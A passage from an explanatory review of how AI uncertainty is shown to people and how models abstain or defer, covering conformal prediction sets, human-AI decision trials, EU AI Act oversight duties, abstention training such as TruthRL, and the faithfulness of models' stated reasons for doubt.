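| Relations | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Only the word-level marks significantly changed agreement. Agreement with right answers rose from 82.7% to 88.6%, but agreement with wrong answers also rose, from 51.7% to 57.3%. The gain and loss roughly cancelled out, so accuracy hardly changed. In a separate table in the paper, agreement with wrong answers rises by 11 percentage points, from 47.2% to 58.3%, which would make the marks look worse.

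Word probabilities may be a poor guide to factual mistakes. A word can have a low probability only because a synonym would fit equally well, as with "large" and "big", while a wrong dose can have a high probability. If most of a wrong answer is unshaded, the reader may assume it is reliable.

The relation-level diagram did not change agreement, but people checked less when they saw it. They followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. The researchers suggest that the diagram may have helped people judge reliability without outside sources. Accuracy did not improve, so checking less at best saved effort.

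The experiment cannot separate the effect of the level of detail from the effects of the display design and the scoring method. The word-level group saw coloured text, the relation-level group saw a diagram and the whole-answer group saw a bar, and the scores they saw came from different methods. A simpler diagram or better word scores might have had different effects.

### How conformal prediction makes a list

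Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible ones. The developer chooses how often the list should contain the right answer. This rate is called coverage, a term also used for the share of predictions a system keeps.

Suppose a developer wants 80% coverage and has nine labelled photographs that the classifier was not trained on. For each photograph, the developer subtracts the softmax probability of the true class from 1, so a higher result means the classifier did worse. The results, from lowest to highest, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90.

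The eighth result, 0.65, becomes the limit. A new photograph is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the order, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. The list therefore includes every class whose probability is at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35:

- A photograph with probabilities of 0.92 for "cat", 0.05 for "dog" and 0.03 for "fox" gets the list "cat".
- One with 0.55 for "cat", 0.38 for "dog" and 0.07 for "fox" gets "cat, dog".
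- One with 0.34 for "cat", 0.33 for "dog" and 0.33 for "fox" gets an empty list, which is a sign of doubt in itself.

The guarantee holds even if the softmax scores are badly calibrated, but the new photographs have to be of the same kind as the nine old ones. It also holds only on average. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease, 90% coverage allows 100 lists to omit the right answer, which could include all 20 patients' lists. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) found in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention...* that coverage of the rarer class could fall below 1%. Setting a separate limit for each class raised it by an average of 61.7 percentage points across 15 datasets. With only two classes, though, a list that contains both shows only that the case is doubtful, so their system sends such cases to a person.

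A list gives less information than a good competency score. In the example above, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same two-class list as 0.64 and 0.36. Someone who has to weigh the consequences of a mistake needs to tell these cases apart. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it is unclear how best to use such a list.

### Two trials with different results

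*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 450 people on three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. People either worked unaided or saw one of two lists, the model's top three answers or a conformal list. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

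Conformal lists led to higher accuracy than top-three lists on all three tasks. On the comments, for example, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with top-three lists. The conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and helped most when they contained only one answer.

The model alone was right on 67.2% of the comments, so people with its help did worse than the model. The same was true for the names, but not for the photographs. The experiment had no group that saw the top answer with a confidence score. A one-item list conveys much the same information as a confident prediction, so the results do not show that lists are better than confidence scores.

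*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal lists of possible labels against softmax scores. In the experiment, 600 people were asked to label photographs with one of 1,000 classes. Some of the photographs had severe blur, snow or frost added. On easy photographs, people did no better with lists, and sometimes did worse. On easy photographs that had been damaged, they were right 79.5% of the time with a conformal list and 89.6% with the top answer and its softmax score.

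The table gives accuracy on hard damaged photographs.

| Help given | Shorter lists (average 30 classes) | Longer lists (average 91 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top answer with score | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten with scores | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal list | 45.1% | 51.1% |

Conformal lists were clearly best in the first column but no better than working alone in the second. The choice of photographs also favoured them, because the classifier's top answer was wrong for all of those in the first column and nine out of ten in the second, while the lists contained the right answer 90% of the time. The guarantee does not cover damaged photographs, and coverage on other damaged photographs was closer to 80%.

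The two trials' results differ partly because checking two or three suggestions is much easier than checking dozens. The trials also used different comparisons. Cresswell and colleagues compared conformal lists with top-three lists that had no scores, while Zhang and colleagues' alternatives included scores, which are useful when the classifier is reliable.

Short lists can still contain distracting answers. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared lists for cervical cells with labels from several experts. The lists reliably contained the true class but often also included unlikely ones.

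Lists can also help some groups more than others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that equalizing coverage across groups widened the differences between groups in how much people's accuracy improved. Groups that are hard for the model need longer lists to reach the same coverage, and longer lists help people less. The researchers recommend giving every group lists of the same average length instead.

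### Limiting people's choices

People may do better if they have to choose from the classifier's list of possible answers. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports higher accuracy under this rule than when people could give any answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that people who were free to ignore the list more often gave a wrong answer when the list contained the right one than gave the right answer when the list lacked it. Some of those wrong answers may have been on the list, and the rule would still have allowed them, so the direct comparison of the two rules is stronger evidence.

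*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a series of decisions. In the experiment, 1,600 people played a game about fighting a wildfire. At each step, an AI scored the burning squares and let the player choose only from those whose scores were close enough to the best. The experiment tested many limits on the allowed difference, from very small ones, where the AI in effect made the choice, to one large enough that the player could choose any burning square.

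With the best setting, players scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and just over 2% higher than the AI alone. The AI alone was already much better than the people, so the second figure matters more. It shows that the players improved slightly on the AI's performance.

This design does not require people to judge when to trust the AI, which they often do badly. But if the AI excludes the right action, they cannot choose it. In a game, they would lose points, and in a hospital, this could prevent a doctor from making the right diagnosis.

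### Do explanations cause over-reliance?

The small egRUE study suggested that an explanation can make a wrong prediction more convincing. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reviews other experiments with similar results. In one on predicting people's income, participants tended to accept more of the AI's wrong predictions when they were shown which features had influenced it. In another on stock trading, people relied too much on confident but wrong predictions, particularly when the AI showed them similar past cases.

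Counterfactual explanations, which show changes to an application that would change the AI's decision, improved accuracy in a study by Cau and Spano. They asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications with different kinds of assistance. Counterfactuals also increased reliance on the AI when it was right, even though people found them harder to understand. Explanations based on features did not improve accuracy compared with the other kinds of assistance.

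Researchers who defend explanations argue that over-reliance depends on how easily people can check the AI. Warren and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since explanations that referred to readily available documents did not significantly increase the use of wrong verdicts, although people still used more than a third of them. But every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show that the documents prevented over-reliance.

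The timing of the AI's advice can also matter. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer. Similarly, PRAIM's safety net for breast screening warned radiologists only after they had judged an examination normal.

The evidence suggests that task design matters more than whether people get an explanation. A wrong answer can mislead people even without an explanation. On the hard, damaged photographs in Zhang and colleagues' trial, people who saw only the AI's top answer and its score did worse than people who had no help.

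### What EU law expects of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

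These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

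The experiments give only limited support for relying on overseers to catch mistakes. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, and overseers behave like the average participant in the fact-checking experiment. They would accept about 18 of the 50 mistakes and question the other 32. They would also question about 252 of the 950 right answers, so they would investigate about 284 cases to find 32 mistakes.

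Trained professionals might do better than this estimate suggests, especially if they have information the AI lacks. They might also do worse, because the AI's mistakes would be much rarer than in the experiment and they might have less than five minutes per case.

Knowing that AI makes mistakes does not seem to be enough to catch them. Many participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment said they checked answers because they knew language models could be wrong, yet people agreed with about half of the wrong answers. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. A provider could measure this share before release by giving trained overseers a realistic mix of right and wrong predictions and counting how many of each they accept.

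Making people choose from the AI's list can improve average accuracy, but overseers must be able to disregard the output, so a high-risk system would still have to let them reject the whole list. Developers could make rejecting it less convenient, for example by asking for a reason. The trials compared free choice with strict limits, so they do not show how much of the benefit would remain if people could reject the list in this way.

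## Language models that classify, abstain or pass a case on

Qwen2.5, the language model in the fact-checking experiment, acted as a classifier because it labelled every claim true or false. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the prompt lists the classes as A, B and C and ends with "Answer: (", the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B" and "C" show which class the model ranks highest.

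*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer whose parcel arrived damaged. When asked what a support agent should do, the model assigns a probability of 0.64 to a refund, 0.21 to a replacement, 0.11 to escalating the case and 0.04 to asking for more information. The top probability is the equivalent of an image classifier's softmax score. When a model writes a short answer instead of choosing from a list, its competency is still the probability that the answer is correct.

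### Four sources of a competency score

The probability of the label's tokens requires no extra computation, but it can stay high when a question makes no sense. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), researchers replaced the treatment in medical questions with other terms, such as toxic substances and made-up words. The models' median probability for their chosen answers stayed above 0.9, almost the same as with the original treatment. Some of these answers may have followed correctly from evidence in the prompt, but users could not tell from the score that a treatment did not exist.

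Writing out reasoning first can inflate this score. Once a model has written "so the capital must be Sydney", it is almost certain to answer "Sydney", whether or not that is correct. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports this effect in models that process images and text. Confidence was lower when the reasoning was longer, so length cannot explain the inflation. The researchers attribute it to the model settling on an answer in its reasoning before formally giving one.

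Developers can also ask a model to state its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model is shown its earlier answer and told to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0% to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%). In a related method, P(True), developers ask the model whether the answer is true and compare the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) suggests that stated confidence comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, so it may contain information that token probabilities lack.

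A language model's stated confidence also responds to things unrelated to whether its answer is correct. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models gave the same partial solutions higher confidence, on average, when the prompt contained additional text. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), suppressing certain phrases in the reasoning changed the models' confidence. Methods that infer confidence from wording have a similar weakness. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a correct answer about sneezing that got a low score because it contained phrases such as "I think".

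Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and group the answers that mean the same thing. Semantic entropy measures how spread out the answers are across the groups, using −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers are "Canberra", two are "Sydney" and one is "Melbourne", the entropy is 0.80, and if all ten agree, it is 0. But a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it ten times and appear completely certain. The method also needs ten extra answers per question.

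The last source is a probe, a small predictor that uses the numbers the model computes internally. Developers mark a set of the model's answers as right or wrong and train the probe to tell them apart. The trained probe adds very little computing time, but marking the answers takes work, and the probe can become outdated if the model is trained further.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a probe to estimate, after every token, the chance that a language model's final answer would be right. Their system stopped the model as soon as the estimate fell below a threshold. Without this system, Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, solved 16% of a set of competition mathematics problems. When the system abandoned 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best competing method. Per 1,000 problems, that is 64 right answers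 and 36 wrong ones, instead of 160 right and 840 wrong.

Asking the model "Can you correctly answer this question?" often worked no better than having it answer every question. The probe also transferred well between school-level and competition problems, although both sets were mathematics.

### A threshold or a trained "I don't know"

An application can withhold or defer any answer that scores below a threshold, and the developer can change that threshold without retraining the model. Developers can instead train the model to choose "I don't know" as one of its answers, in which case the training determines when it abstains.

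GLiDE, a family of models that Fastino Labs built for choosing among listed options, supports both abstaining and passing a case on. For knowledge questions, Allahyar and colleagues based the training on whether an earlier version of the model could answer correctly and how confident it was. An application can accept "I don't know" when GLiDE chooses it, and pass the case on when GLiDE chooses any other answer with a score below a threshold. Suppose GLiDE scores "Paris" at 0.55, "Lyon" at 0.20 and "I don't know" at 0.25. It chooses "Paris", but an application with a threshold of 0.80 would pass the question to a person.

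The table shows how different thresholds affect GLiDE V1.2, which has 27 billion parameters. The figures come from a sample of questions used by the Hugging Face Decision Index, a public ranking of such models.

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 2.6% |

GLiDE's calibration error was 2.0%, the lowest among the ten highest-ranked models, without temperature scaling or any other correction. Its average confidence was 1.1 percentage points higher than its accuracy, while the other nine models were overconfident by 2.5 to 10.5 points. Allahyar and colleagues attribute this to the training, in which GLiDE learned to match both the right answer and the probabilities other models gave to all the options. Some of those probabilities came from a model that had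 reasoned about the question first.

The error is low overall but larger at some confidence levels and on some kinds of task. Judging from the figures in the table, answers with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 were right only about 67% of the time. Calibration error was much higher on knowledge questions (7.5%) than on language tasks (1.8%), so developers of an application that mostly handles knowledge questions should check its threshold on those.

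The testing company Artificial Analysis has a separate index that includes a test of whether models withhold answers when they should. In November 2026, GLiDE V1.2 scored 72.5 on the index, compared with 66.0 for Google's Gemini Decision 1 and 60.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The index combines several abilities, so it does not show which model is best calibrated.

### What training a model to abstain adds

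Thresholds and abstention training are hard to compare because they can leave different numbers of questions unanswered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might do as well as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. They therefore set each threshold so that the model using it answers the same share of questions as the model trained to abstain.

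The researchers tested three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on factual questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, which the models had to answer from memory. The strongest form of abstention training was TruthRL, which gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, 26.9% of the answers that the TruthRL-trained models gave were wrong, compared with 31.3% when the researchers applied a semantic entropy threshold to the original models.

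To explain the difference, they separated the effect of better answers from that of better choices about which answers to withhold. The table shows this for Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, with counts calculated from the study's percentages. Both methods answered 72.7 of every 100 questions.

| Per 100 questions | Threshold | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the original model | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Of these, withheld | 23.7 | 23.5 |
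| Net number corrected by training | 0 | 4.5 |
| Wrong answers remaining | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Selective risk | 22.1% | 16.2% |

The model trained with TruthRL gave fewer wrong answers because the training had also taught it to answer more questions correctly. It was no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

The threshold matched TruthRL only when the confidence score was good at identifying wrong answers. On average over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the original model was wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined to answer. Of the answers withheld by a threshold, 84.6% were wrong with semantic entropy, 74.8% with P(True) and 59.5% with token probability. If answers had been withheld at random, about 55% would have been wrong, so token probability was little better than chance here. The similar softmax score is hard to beat for image classifiers on familiar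 images. The language models reasoned before answering, which may have inflated their token probabilities.

If better answers explain TruthRL's advantage, ordinary training for accuracy should help as much. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method they call TAPS, which rewards the model with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then applies a threshold. The table gives average selective risk at the same coverage, using a probe for both thresholds. R-Tuning trains a model to add whether it is sure of its answer, and UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

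| Compared with | Abstention training | Threshold on original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on the original model. The evidence that TAPS beats TruthRL is less clear. TAPS had a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons with three versions of TruthRL, which differed in their reward for abstaining, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. This advantage comes from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS's risk was about 5 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was slightly higher on average.

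TAPS has a clearer advantage in control, because a developer can choose any coverage by moving the threshold. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining gave much less control. When "I don't know" earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, Qwen2.5 answered almost everything. Raising the reward to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and further increases had little effect. A developer could add a threshold to a model trained to abstain, but this would only withhold more answers, without recovering those the model had declined to give.

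Accuracy training often made the models' own confidence signals less informative, especially for Llama, although training a new probe on the updated model largely solved this. The study covers only small models and short factual answers, so the results may differ for larger models or longer tasks.

All the questions in the study had a known answer, but a model should also abstain when a question has a false premise or leaves out a necessary detail. According to *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025), Meta's researchers found that reasoning ability made models worse at abstaining on their benchmark of unanswerable questions, and that models often invented the missing details.

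### Checking a claim condition by condition

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system for checking scientific claims that can show what information is missing, which a competency score does not. A language model splits each claim into conditions, usually two to four, and marks the essential ones. A second model compares each condition with the evidence and labels the condition as supported, contradicted or missing evidence. The system rejects the claim if the evidence contradicts any essential condition and accepts it if the evidence supports all of them. Otherwise, it answers "not enough information".

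Suppose a system is checking the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure in children, but the evidence covers only adults. The system could report that the evidence supports the effect in adults but that evidence on children is missing, so a researcher would know what to look for.

The system's confidence score loses this detail. For each essential condition, the system takes the difference between the strongest support and the strongest contradiction, then uses the largest difference as the score. If the drug's effect has 0.95 for support and 0.05 for contradiction, the score is at least 0.90, even if there is no evidence about children. A condition with no evidence also gets the same difference, zero, as one with equally strong evidence on each side.

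Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the system with six language models and concluded that abstention substantially reduced errors, but their figures give only limited support for this. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, withholding the least confident 20% of answers raised the error rate for all six models. With GPT-4o mini, for example, it rose from 51.5% to 56.0%.

On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the same step lowered the error rate from about 60% to 50%. But a version that ignored the evidence and defaulted to "not enough information" was right every time, which implies that this was the correct answer for every claim in the test. The result therefore cannot show whether the system recognises true or false claims.

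Splitting questions into conditions also reduced accuracy. On PubMedQA, the system was right 55% of the time when it checked each question as a whole, but only 35% when GPT-5.2 split the questions and 37.5% when Mistral Large did. Splitting allows the system to name a missing condition, but the tests did not measure how often it named the right one.

### Written reasons for doubt

A language model can also write a reason for its doubt, such as an ambiguous question or conflicting evidence. The reason is faithful if it names what caused the doubt. One test is to remove the stated cause. If a model cites an ambiguous word but is no more confident after someone clarifies the word, the ambiguity was probably not the main cause.

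How certain a model sounds is a poor guide to its confidence. Researchers measure this by comparing how certain a statement sounds with how often the model contradicts it when asked again. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to confidence. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026).

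*MetaFaith* (2025) found that models scored about 0.5 or lower when not instructed to express uncertainty, and often sounded certain when they were very uncertain. Adding such instructions raised the score by up to 0.2. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead fine-tunes a model on answers whose wording matches its confidence.

A model's reasoning may also reveal little about why it chose an answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested eight models on 200 factual questions with different prompts. A model's reasoning for opposite answers to the same question was 96% as similar as its reasoning for matching answers. The researchers recommend looking at the model's expressions of confidence instead of its arguments.

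Other evidence suggests caution about those expressions too. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that the confidence models stated during their reasoning rarely reflected their errors. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.15 between stated confidence and whether a model committed to an answer.

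A model's reasoning may be least reliable when the model is uncertain. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured whether answers depended on the reasoning steps that should have supported them. Answers that departed more from those steps tended to be more uncertain, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets, but there was no clear link for the reasoning as a whole. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that SHAP explanations were less stable for ambiguous inputs.

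*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a method meant to explain where a model's uncertainty comes from. Warren and colleagues found that participants rated explanations of uncertainty as more helpful than a verdict and a percentage alone, but found no clear improvement in the participants' decisions.

An unfaithful reason can do more harm when another system acts on it. In *EARS* (2026), a specialised model that abstains sends an explanation to the system that gave it the task. The paper cites a benchmark in which language models struggled to identify the root cause of uncertainty. If a model gives a vague question as its reason for abstaining when it lacks the necessary knowledge, the receiving system may ask the user for more details instead of passing the case to a more capable model.
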